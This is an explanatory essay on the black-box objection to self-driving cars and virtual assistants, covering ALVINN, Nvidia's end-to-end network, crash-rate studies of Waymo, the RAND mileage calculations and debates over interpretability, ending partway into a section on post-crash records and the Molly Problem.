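# The black-box objection to self-driving cars and virtual assistants, and the explanations people demanded

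## How cars and assistants came to run on learned software

The black-box objection is that nobody can say why a machine did what it did when its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Since about 2016, journalists, researchers, regulators and ordinary users have raised it against self-driving cars and virtual assistants, which are programs such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri that answer or act on spoken or written requests. A black box here is a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe, though the people concerned can't tell why it produced a given output. (The term has a different meaning in aviation, where a black box is a recorder that helps investigators find out what happened.) People asked for explanations, but they meant different things by the word: a record after a crash, a message to the driver, an account of the software's inner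 workings, a reason in words, or a legal justification.

When software is written by hand, a programmer can usually explain what it did by looking up the rule that another programmer wrote. In cars and assistants, developers replaced these rules with learned software piece by piece.

### Learning to drive by imitation

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the right answers. For steering, the easiest way to get right answers is to record a human driver. A camera films the road while a sensor measures how far the driver has turned the wheel, and that measurement serves as the right answer for each picture.

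Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, built an early system of this kind, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a first version that learned from simulated pictures of roads. It often did poorly where real roads differed from the simulated ones, for instance on a curve sharper than those in the training set. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau replaced the simulation with a human driver in a converted Chevrolet van. The camera picture, shrunk to 30 by 32 points, supplied 960 inputs to five intermediate units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

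The network was trained to produce values that peaked at the direction the driver chose and fell off smoothly on either side. A unit at distance d from that direction should produce e^(−d²/10), which is close to 1 when d is small and close to 0 when d is large. The back-propagation algorithm calculated which way to change each weight to bring the network's output closer to these targets. After about five minutes of training at four miles an hour, the van could drive itself, even on parts of the road not covered in training.

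A competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, so a network trained to imitate one gets no examples of what to do at the edge, where its own small errors will eventually take the car. To fix this, Pomerleau made 14 shifted copies of every picture, as if the van were too far to the left or right, and corrected the steering for each one.

Under the older method, a programmer decided which features of the scene mattered, wrote detectors for them, and wrote a procedure that turned their positions into a steering direction. Ernst Dickmanns, in Munich, had built a system of this kind that could do 60 miles an hour on the autobahn but was of little use except on motorways. ALVINN could handle dirt tracks, cycle paths and two-lane highways because it learned which features mattered through training instead of having a programmer choose them, so nobody knew in advance which features it would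 use.

### The grass and the bridge

In 1991 Pomerleau was riding in a Humvee that one of his networks was steering. When it came to a bridge, it swerved to one side, and he grabbed the wheel in time. Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, published in Scientific American 25 years later, describes the incident and explains that the network had been following the roadside grass, which the bridge didn't have.

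Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), described the same fault more exactly, for a multi-lane highway. He had trained the network on less than two miles of road, where the upper left corner of the picture always contained grass, which appeared as a dark triangle. The triangle grew as the van drifted left, so its size was an excellent guide to how sharply to steer right. Training therefore put large weights on the corners of the picture and little weight on the middle, where the road was. On a bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. On 32 test pictures with a guardrail in that corner, the steering error was more than double the average for the whole test set, which Pomerleau judged enough to take the van off the road.

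Pomerleau could see the cause of the network's trouble with guardrails by displaying its weights as a picture, with bright squares for positive values and dark ones for negative. He first added random speckle to the training pictures, a standard way to stop a network relying on chance details in its examples. This made the driving worse, because the speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible. He then painted artificial objects into three of every four training pictures, mostly near the upper corners, so that the network could not rely on the corners. After that, the network handled the guardrail pictures as well as the others. Pomerleau (1992) reported in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that a network trained this way on two miles of highway later drove 21.2 miles by itself at up to 55 miles an hour.

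One of the thesis's central claims is that neural networks are "not just black boxes", and the episode supports it. He proposed a cause, acted on it, and the fault went away. But the network had only a few thousand weights, few enough to print on a page, and he explained the failure only after it happened.

### One pedestrian, two designs

Most driving software after ALVINN gave neural networks a smaller role. A modular system splits the work into stages, and engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a survey of the field, lists some of the separate models in such a system, such as detectors for signs, lights, cars and pedestrians, models that mark lanes, and models that track moving objects. According to *Arguing Machines* (2017), these systems used deep learning (training networks with many layers) only in the first step,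 interpreting the scene.

In a modular system, if a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead, a detector draws a box around part of the camera picture and labels it "pedestrian", with a confidence of perhaps 0.94. A tracker links that box to the boxes in earlier frames and calculates that the person is moving towards the lane at walking pace. A prediction stage projects the movement a few seconds ahead, and the projected path crosses the car's. The planner compares several possible paths for the car and selects one that slows to a stop, which a controller converts into brake pressure. If the car still hits the pedestrian, an engineer can go through the log to find the stage that went wrong. The detector may have labelled the pedestrian "cyclist", or the predicted path may have stopped at the kerb. It is harder to find out why the detector got the label wrong, because the detector is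 itself a trained network.

An end-to-end system uses one trained network to map sensor data to a path or to control commands. Given the same pictures, the network runs them through many layers of arithmetic and outputs a path that slows to a stop, because human drivers in its training data slowed down in similar scenes. No step in between has to correspond to "pedestrian" or "will cross in two seconds". An engineer can record every number in the network at the moment of the crash and still be unable to explain why the car acted as it did.

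Many designs fall between the two. The survey describes one that first estimates a few quantities a person would recognise, such as the distance to surrounding cars, and uses them to steer. *Arguing Machines* cites another that learns to interpret the scene as a side task, which improves its driving. Products labelled "end-to-end" can therefore differ in how much of their internal workings an engineer can read.

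### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how they divide the driving between human and car. At level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both, but a human must watch the road throughout and is responsible for what happens. Both levels count as driver assistance. From level 3 upwards the car has an automated driving system, which does all the driving while it is engaged and needs no supervision. At level 3 a person must still be ready to take over when alerted. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help but works only in set places or conditions. A level 5 car, which nobody sells, would drive anywhere a person could.

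The levels don't describe how the software works. A learned network can be used in an assistance feature or a driverless taxi, but the two differ in who is there to catch its mistakes and whom people question afterwards.

### Nvidia's car and two magazine articles

In 2016 engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia took up Pomerleau's idea with far more computing power. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network of about 250,000 adjustable numbers on some 72 hours of human driving. The network took in the picture from a single front-facing camera and produced one number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres (on a straight road r is infinite, so 1/r is zero). Training minimised the mean squared error, the average of (network's 1/r − driver's 1/r)² over all the pictures.

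On a typical trip from the company's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. In simulation, the engineers had counted each human takeover as six seconds without self-steering. At that rate, 98% means one takeover every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of the Garden State Parkway without a takeover. The network did not control the brakes, so the safety of the pedestrian in the example above would have depended entirely on the human driver.

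Bojarski and colleagues openly gave up some interpretability in the hope of better performance. They argued that engineers choose intermediate steps such as lane detection partly because people can interpret them, which does not guarantee the best driving. They expected a network trained as a whole towards the final result to drive better with fewer parts. They added that nobody could clearly separate the layers that recognise the road from the layers that steer. They also asked for better ways to display what happened inside the network, and the company followed up with *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017).

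The wider public learned of the problem through Will Knight, a journalist at MIT Technology Review. His first article on it, *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, came out in 2016, shortly after the driver of a Tesla Model S died in Florida when the car hit a truck while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Knight pointed out that carmakers were training more and more of their software and that failures in such software can be difficult to explain. He mentioned Nvidia's car and quoted Karl Iagnemma, an MIT research scientist who had founded the automated-taxi company nuTonomy. Iagnemma said that engineers train an end-to-end deep learning system on examples of safe driving, but that its output is "a fairly inscrutable function".

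The article links Iagnemma's comments about end-to-end networks with Tesla's Autopilot, but the two need separating. Tesla had not disclosed exactly how Autopilot worked. The learned software that Knight could identify, supplied by Mobileye, recognised vehicles, signs and lane markings, which is the job of one stage in a modular system. Knight was more careful in the article than in his headline, writing that finding the feature that led to an error might be hard, "though not impossible". Iagnemma feared an overreaction to a single accident.

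"The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI" followed in 2017 and made the complaint famous. It opened with Nvidia's car. In the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *A Big Problem With AI*, the article said the car had not followed "a single instruction provided by an engineer or programmer" and had taught itself to drive by watching a human. This was slightly too strong, because Nvidia's engineers had discarded all footage in which the driver was not keeping to a lane, and had written the corrections that taught the car to recover from a drift. But the article was right that no engineer had written down how to recognise a road. Knight then moved on to medicine, the courts and the military. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition put the article first in a 2018 collection on bias, *人工知能は公平か？*, under a title that translates roughly as "The choice left to humanity: not to trust AI, not to use it".

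### What happens to a spoken request

Assistants were modular for most of their history. Take the request "Alexa, turn off the kitchen light at ten". A small network in the speaker runs constantly, checking only for the wake word, "Alexa". When it detects the word, the device starts sending audio to the company's servers, where a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. An interpreter matches the text to one of a fixed list of intents, here "switch device off", and fills in the device and time. Hand-written code for that intent then schedules the command and picks a reply from a template, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

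Training produced the wake-word detector, the recogniser and much of the interpreter, but people wrote the list of intents and the code behind each one. When the assistant turned off the wrong light, the company's engineers could see whether the recogniser had transcribed "kitchen" incorrectly or the interpreter had filled in the wrong device, even if the owner could not.

Large language models, networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, changed the middle of this chain. The model receives the request, the conversation so far and a written description of the available tools, such as the lights, the calendar and a web search. It then generates either a reply or a command to one of the tools. "It's too bright in here" can now dim a lamp even though no programmer foresaw the phrase. The log still shows the command sent to the lamp, but it no longer shows an entry in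 a fixed list linking the words to that command, because the link is somewhere in the model's weights, much as in Nvidia's car.

### What runs on learned software in late 2026

Tesla has gone furthest in advertising the end-to-end design. On 21 November 2026 it began sending version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to early-access customers. It described the update as upgrading "every part of the end-to-end driving network" in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model* reports that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the car carries a compact generative model that works from the recent output of a vision network. Both descriptions come from Tesla, and no outsider has checked the architecture.

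According to the release notes, Tesla's driver-assistance product and its Robotaxi service share that vision network, so the same learned component now serves both assisted and automated driving. Owners must supervise their cars, while Robotaxis drive unsupervised in parts of six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still require a safety driver in the Robotaxis. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that Robotaxis had driven nearly two million unsupervised miles by the end of September, and that Tesla may let owners' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the Robotaxi zones.

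Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google, has far more experience, with over 200 million miles without a human driver according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). It is less clear how much of its planner is learned. HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026* (2026), a contributor's post and a weak source, describes Waymo as using deep learning for perception and prediction while keeping more structure in planning and control. The post also reports that the newest version includes a model trained from Google's Gemini, which takes in both pictures and language, for scenes that need some interpretation, such as a car on fire in the road.

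The change is broader among assistants. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt around large language models. Google has been moving its phones and home speakers from Google Assistant to Gemini. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that a new Siri would be based on Gemini models.

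## What the black-box objection claims, and whether it holds

People who call a driving system a black box may mean that its maker won't show them the software, that they couldn't follow the software if they saw it, or that the engineers can't follow it either. Each complaint has a different remedy, and a company can withhold its software even if it uses no machine learning.

### Four kinds of opacity

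Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in software that sorts and ranks, such as spam filters and credit scoring, and all three apply to cars as well. A company or a state may keep a system's workings secret, the public may lack the technical knowledge to read code, or the opacity may come from the scale and nature of machine learning. In the third case, even an expert with full access may be unable to follow a trained network, because nothing forces its weights to line up with steps in human reasoning.

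In *A Laboratory on the Road*, a study of European approval rules, Eriksson (2026) added a fourth kind. A car's behaviour depends partly on other drivers, pedestrians and the weather, so some of it emerges only on the road. Nobody can find that part by reading the software, however clear it is.

If a car follows rules that engineers wrote by hand and the company keeps secret, outsiders can't tell why it braked. A court order or an inspector can end the secrecy, and an expert can then trace the braking to a line of code and explain it to a jury. But the expert can't tell from the code how the rules will work in traffic. A rule to keep a two-second gap looks sensible, but on a busy road other drivers keep filling the gap, so the car keeps dropping back and the queue behind it grows.

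If a company published every weight of an end-to-end network, the finished network would no longer be secret, though the training footage might still be private. Experts could hardly read the weights any better than the public could, and a printout of the weights in Nvidia's network would explain nothing. But outsiders could run the network on pictures they chose and look for failures, much as Pomerleau did with guardrails. They still wouldn't learn how other drivers react to the car.

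A human driver is opaque in most of the same ways. No neuroscientist can read a decision to brake from the driver's brain cells, and the driver's own account may be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, gave its quality as their reason, and denied that position had affected their choice. Drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle often say that they looked and saw nothing, an account that is probably honest but explains little. Human traffic also produces behaviour that nobody planned. In 2008 Japanese physicists reported that when 22 people tried to drive round a circular track at a steady speed, a stop-and-go jam formed by itself.

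### The argument step by step

Critics rarely set the objection out in full. Put together from its usual parts, the argument runs like this:

1. If nobody can say why a system acts as it does, nobody can predict when it will fail.
2. If nobody can predict its failures, nobody can fix them, and nobody can fairly take the blame for them.
3. Testing cannot make up for the missing reasons.
4. So companies should not put the system on the road.

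The worry about unpredictable failures comes from Will Knight's articles. In their research survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) put more weight on accountability and on the trust of passengers and pedestrians. In their view, AI systems make decisions in an inherently different way from people, so some of what a car does will seem strange to its users, and it should explain its actions to them. Neither version of the objection covers what would happen if the cars stayed off the road. People would keep driving, so the conclusion also depends on how well people drive.

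### Predicting failures

Pomerleau's bridge is good evidence that knowing why a system acts as it does helps people predict its behavior. Once he knew that his network steered by the grass, he could predict that it would fail wherever something else replaced the grass. He could not have learned this from any number of successful miles on grassy roads.

But people can predict a good deal without knowing the reasons. An insurer can't say why a particular 18-year-old will crash, yet it can set premiums that cover the claims of 18-year-olds as a group. Driverless cars now have enough crashes on file for similar group predictions. Their operators must file crash reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in those reports from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national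 sample of crashes reported to police.

Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was 23% to 46% as large, depending on which minor incidents Jang excluded. Single-vehicle crashes were also much rarer. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times it was hit from behind. For human drivers, the ratio was one to one.

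Jang needed no access to anyone's software for this. But a language model sorted the reports into crash types, and its answers matched the regulator's coded data in only 74% of the cases where Jang could check. The mix of crash types also doesn't show how often crashes happen. The rear-end figure is more reliable because it comes from coded data about which parts of the vehicles touched. It supports the prediction that when a driverless taxi is in a rear-end crash, the other driver will usually have hit it from behind.

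Knowing the reasons for a system's behavior also doesn't guarantee that anyone will foresee its failures. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car then dragged her 20 feet, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Cruise said in its recall notice that after such a collision its cars might try to pull over out of traffic when they should stay where they were. The policy of pulling over after a crash is easy to understand, but the engineers had failed to allow for a person under the car.

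The claim that nobody can predict the failures of an unexplained system is therefore too strong. Even without explanations, engineers can predict roughly how often such a system will fail, and in what way, on roads like the ones it has already driven. Their predictions are much weaker for roads that differ in a way nobody has thought of, and the grass was such a difference.

### Fixing faults and placing blame

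Engineers can repair learned software without knowing why it failed. They collect more examples of the situation that caused trouble, add them to the training data, train again and check whether the failure has gone. But the weights that produce the car's behaviour beside a guardrail also produce its behaviour elsewhere, so the engineers must repeat all their tests to find out what else the repair has changed and whether it has damaged something that used to work. Pomerleau could aim his repair at a cause, but engineers who don't know the cause can only address the cases they have seen and hope that similar ones improve too.

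Assigning blame requires less knowledge of the network than the black-box objection implies. In their survey, Omeiza and colleagues borrow a definition of accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision met the relevant standards, and to hold someone responsible if it did not. If a car runs a red light, a court needs to know the colour of the light, the position of the car and who was operating it, but not the network's weights. Omeiza and colleagues attribute the difficulty of assigning responsibility mainly to the number of parties who contribute to perception, planning and control, which can leave nobody responsible. A car that runs on hand-written code from several suppliers has the same problem.

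Authorities have acted without waiting for an explanation of the network. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. After the Cruise crash, California suspended the company's permits. Knowing more about the network's weights would not have settled whether the Arizona prosecutors charged the right party.

Secrecy is more often the obstacle. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) relied on operators' written accounts of their crashes. It is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Nearly all the accounts had passages blacked out, and operators had blacked out some entirely. The wording of the accounts also matters. Jang found 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the driverless car had run into the other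 vehicle. The language model, given only the operator's account, produced the same result in seven of them. Regulators could remedy this by requiring fuller reports, which would need no advance in the science of neural networks.

### How many miles would be enough

If a company can't explain a car's decisions, it can still drive the car and record what happens. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the car would have to drive to demonstrate its safety.

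In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile, F, was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The chance of driving a mile without a death is R = 1 − F. If every mile carries the same risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would very probably complete a short test without killing anyone. Over a million miles its chance of doing so is about 99%, so a clean million miles proves almost nothing. The test has to be long enough that such a car would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. That means finding the n for which Rⁿ = 0.05:

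n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = −2.996 / (−1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The formula is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the level of confidence, here 0.95. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that the car has no fatal crashes during the test. Meeting it would show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also asked harder questions, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

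| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

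The RAND report *Driving to Safety* concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing a car, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever method they used.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an SAE International paper, objected that RAND and others had used the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposed a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the simple formula above, but it does apply to some of RAND's other results. For example, RAND's normal formula gives about 78 million miles as the distance needed to show that a car is 80% safer than human drivers. That can't be right, because even with a perfect record it would take 275 million miles to show that the car was no worse.

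A more basic reply is that nobody starts from total ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, one researcher pointed out that no company would develop a vehicle without first taking many precautions. The researcher thought it sensible to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence the company already had.

Far fewer miles are enough if engineering checks have already shown that a car is probably safe. Suppose, for example, that the checks leave a 90% chance that the car is ten times safer than human drivers and a 10% chance that it is twice as deadly. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) lowers the chance that the car is twice as deadly from 10% to about 1.4%.

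Engineers get some of their early confidence in a system from inspecting its code and what each stage passes to the next. A learned end-to-end network gives them less to inspect, so they start with less confidence, and the company has to drive extra miles to make up for the missing reasons.

### Waymo's crash record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, the Google project that became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo has since driven enough miles for meaningful comparisons.

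*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), written by Waymo's own researchers, is the latest of these to have passed peer review. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. For eleven types of crash, it compares Waymo's rate with a human rate calculated from state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower than the human rate.

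IIHS then checked the record independently, in a preprint it has submitted to a journal. Operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact, even a scraped bumper, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports of 977 incidents and dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 to the police.

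Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on very few crashes.

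The study found no fatal crashes, but this is very little evidence of how Waymo's fatal crash rate compares with the human one. At the human rate for those roads, a fleet of ordinary drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles on average, and would have about a one in three chance of having none. The evidence on cyclist crashes is just as limited. Waymo had three, a rate 19% above the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate.

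Waymo's own count is much larger, at about 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company reports 0.01 crashes per million miles with a serious injury or worse, compared with 0.21 for its human benchmark. The total is close to RAND's 275 million, but it doesn't meet RAND's test, because the test allows no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That death counts even though the Waymo wasn't to blame, because the human death rate also includes crashes involving drivers who did nothing wrong. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million.

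Differences in road type and occupancy make the comparison less clear. The IIHS study left out motorways, which driverless Waymos did not yet use, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, against 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Mileage by type of road was not available, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from easier roads. About half of the Waymos in the crashes IIHS counted were also empty, so there was nobody inside who could be hurt. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of human ones. Among driverless cars with people in them, the share was 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap.

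Crash counts also leave out some of what bothers people about these cars. Streetsblog listed Waymos that parked in bicycle lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles, and none of that appears in the IIHS figures. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the news release for the study, IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

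For crashes and injuries in the places where Waymo drives, testing seems to have made up for much of the lack of explanations. It has not yet done so for deaths. The evidence arrived only after the public was already sharing the road with the cars, much as Kalra and Paddock had expected.

### When the software changes

All these figures mix many versions of the software. The researcher on the System Safety list noted that past miles count in full only if nothing relevant has changed, and companies change driving software often. A company whose fleet covers 100 million miles a year would need at least two weeks after an update to show that the new version injures people no more often than human drivers do. It would need nearly three years to show the same for deaths, and by then it would probably have replaced that version several times.

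An average over many versions can also hide a bad one. If a company's cars drive 95 million miles with a fifth of the human injury rate, and then five million with a new version at twice the human rate, the overall injury rate is still 71% lower than that of human drivers, and a regulator who saw only the total would not notice the problem.

Waymo answers that its results have stayed steady. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that Waymo had added airports and a new city, Atlanta, and that its safety performance "remained robust". The company reported 86% fewer injury crashes in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles. Teoh and colleagues made a similar point by comparing the 68% reduction they found with the 64% and 55% reductions in earlier studies, though they warned that the result might not hold in new places or for other companies.

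A steady record over many updates is evidence of how carefully a company tests before each release. It is a better guide to the next routine update than a count of miles, but it is less useful for judging a new design. Tesla's statement that version 15 upgraded every part of its driving network is therefore a reason to put less trust in miles driven on earlier versions.

### Hinton on judging by results

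Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, rejects the demand for explanations. In a 2018 interview with Wired, while he was working at Google, he said it would be a "complete disaster" if regulators insisted on knowing how an AI system works. He argued that people can't explain most of what they do, and that asking them why they hired somebody forces them to make up a story. He said neural networks have a similar problem, because if simple rules could pick out a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have written them long ago. He thought regulators should judge systems by how they perform, for instance by whether a self-driving car kills fewer people than a human driver.

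In 2020 he illustrated the point on Twitter with a cancer patient who can choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

The example is effective because it gives the reader the cure rates, but the equivalent rates for driving are hard to establish. When Hinton gave the interview, no company had driven nearly far enough to know whether its cars killed fewer people than human drivers did. Companies other than Waymo still publish little or nothing about their mileage, as Teoh and colleagues point out. Even a fleet with no injuries would need to drive 3.9 million miles to show that it was no worse than human drivers, and Tesla's Robotaxis have driven nearly two million miles unsupervised, about half that distance. The patient also chooses the surgeon and takes the risk, whereas a pedestrian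 can't choose which cars come down the street.

Hinton's standard is stricter than it sounds, because it excuses a company from explaining its network only if the company produces good figures instead. Waymo can do so for crashes and injuries in the cities where it now operates, so the black-box objection doesn't justify keeping its cars off the road there. The objection does hold against a company that can't explain its network and can't or won't show its record.

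### A double standard?

Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), an organisation of American state safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting human drivers' crash record. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made the same complaint about explanations, that people hold machines to a higher standard than humans.

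Zerilli and colleagues worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People normally justify an action by giving their beliefs and aims. A driver might say, "I braked because I thought she was going to step out," and nobody expects an account of the driver's nerve cells. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls understanding behaviour through beliefs and aims the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of a machine's decisions should be of the same kind, and that rules requiring an account of its inner architecture may demand more than is necessary or helpful.

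This is convincing as an argument about justification. If "I thought she was going to step out" is enough from a driver, it is hard to see why a company should also have to supply a map of its network.

But people also want explanations so that they can predict what will happen next, and humans are easier to predict because they resemble one another, not because they can introspect. An examiner can pass a learner after less than an hour on the road because she can assume the learner knows what nearly every adult knows, such as that a bridge is still a road even though the grass stops. She can't assume this of a network, and she would have been wrong to assume it of Pomerleau's. A fault in a fleet's software is also in every car at once, unlike a fault in one human driver. These are good reasons to require more evidence of how the machine will behave in unfamiliar conditions, but an explanation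 is only one way to get that evidence.

The police figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they show how people drive, not how well a person could drive. Teoh and colleagues regard comparisons with either standard as legitimate, and warn that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a car "safe". A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis probably wants to compare them with the average driver, since they will replace trips by all sorts of drivers. A sober, careful person deciding whether to ride in one would want the stricter comparison, which the published rates don't provide.

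### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks both sides of this argument accept too much. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she criticizes the usual practice of building a black box and then a second model to explain it. She argues that the explanation can't be fully faithful, because if it matched the original model in every case, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the black box. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

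She also denies that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Her best-known example comes from the American courts, where a commercial tool called COMPAS used a secret formula to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. Rudin and her colleagues produced three short rules, based on age, sex and the number of previous offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well. She argues that for many problems, many different models fit the data almost equally well, so there's a good chance that at least one is simple enough to read. Developers seldom look for it, partly because companies can charge for a secret model more easily than for three rules.

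*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) directly answers Hinton's surgeon example. It describes a conference audience given a very similar choice, between a human surgeon and a more reliable robot that could not explain itself. Rudin and Radin objected that nobody had said why the robot had to be a black box.

It is uncertain how far the reply applies to driving. Criminal records fit in a short table whose columns, such as age or number of arrests, already have a meaning, whereas a camera picture consists of millions of brightness values that mean nothing individually. Decades of work on hand-written detectors showed how hard it is to recognise a pedestrian from those values using readable rules. Rudin's group has built image networks that explain a label by showing similar parts of training pictures. These networks distinguish bird species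 almost as accurately as ordinary ones, but that task is very different from merging into traffic. Other researchers have tried to build driving networks that base their decisions on concepts people recognise.

Rudin's argument is stronger for the planner. Once the car has a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, the data look much more like the court records she works with, and engineers have long written planners that people can read. Rudin would ask Nvidia's engineers to prove that a network trained as a whole drives better before they gave up the readable version. Someone would have to run both designs on the same roads with the same sensors and publish the crashes and miles for each. Most companies don't yet publish the miles for the design they use.

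## Explanations after a crash: what the vehicle saw and did

After a crash, people usually ask first where the car was, how fast it was going, whether its software had detected the person it hit, and when it began to brake. The explanation they want is a record that police officers, investigators and lawyers can use without taking the company's word for anything. Producing one doesn't require understanding a neural network, but someone has to decide before the crash what the car will store, and people outside the company have to be able to get the record and read it.

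### The Molly Problem

The Molly Problem is a scenario in which a self-driving car with nobody in it hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, with no witnesses. The question is what should happen next. The scenario came out of a focus group on AI for driving at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. ITU's web page *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* offers it as an alternative to the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whom a runaway vehicle will kill. In ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), the group suggested that such puzzles may have drawn attention away from practical questions. The group deliberately left out how the car came to hit Molly so that people would think about the many ways it could happen.

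The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which *AGI Road Safety* (Balcombe, 2022) discusses alongside Molly's case, requires drivers to stop after a crash, leave useful traces undisturbed where they safely can, and notify the police if anyone is hurt. A car with no one inside can do none of this unless its software detects that it has hit someone. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the focus group, says in Swissinfo's *On the road to regulating self-driving cars* that there were no standards for detecting collisions with pedestrians.

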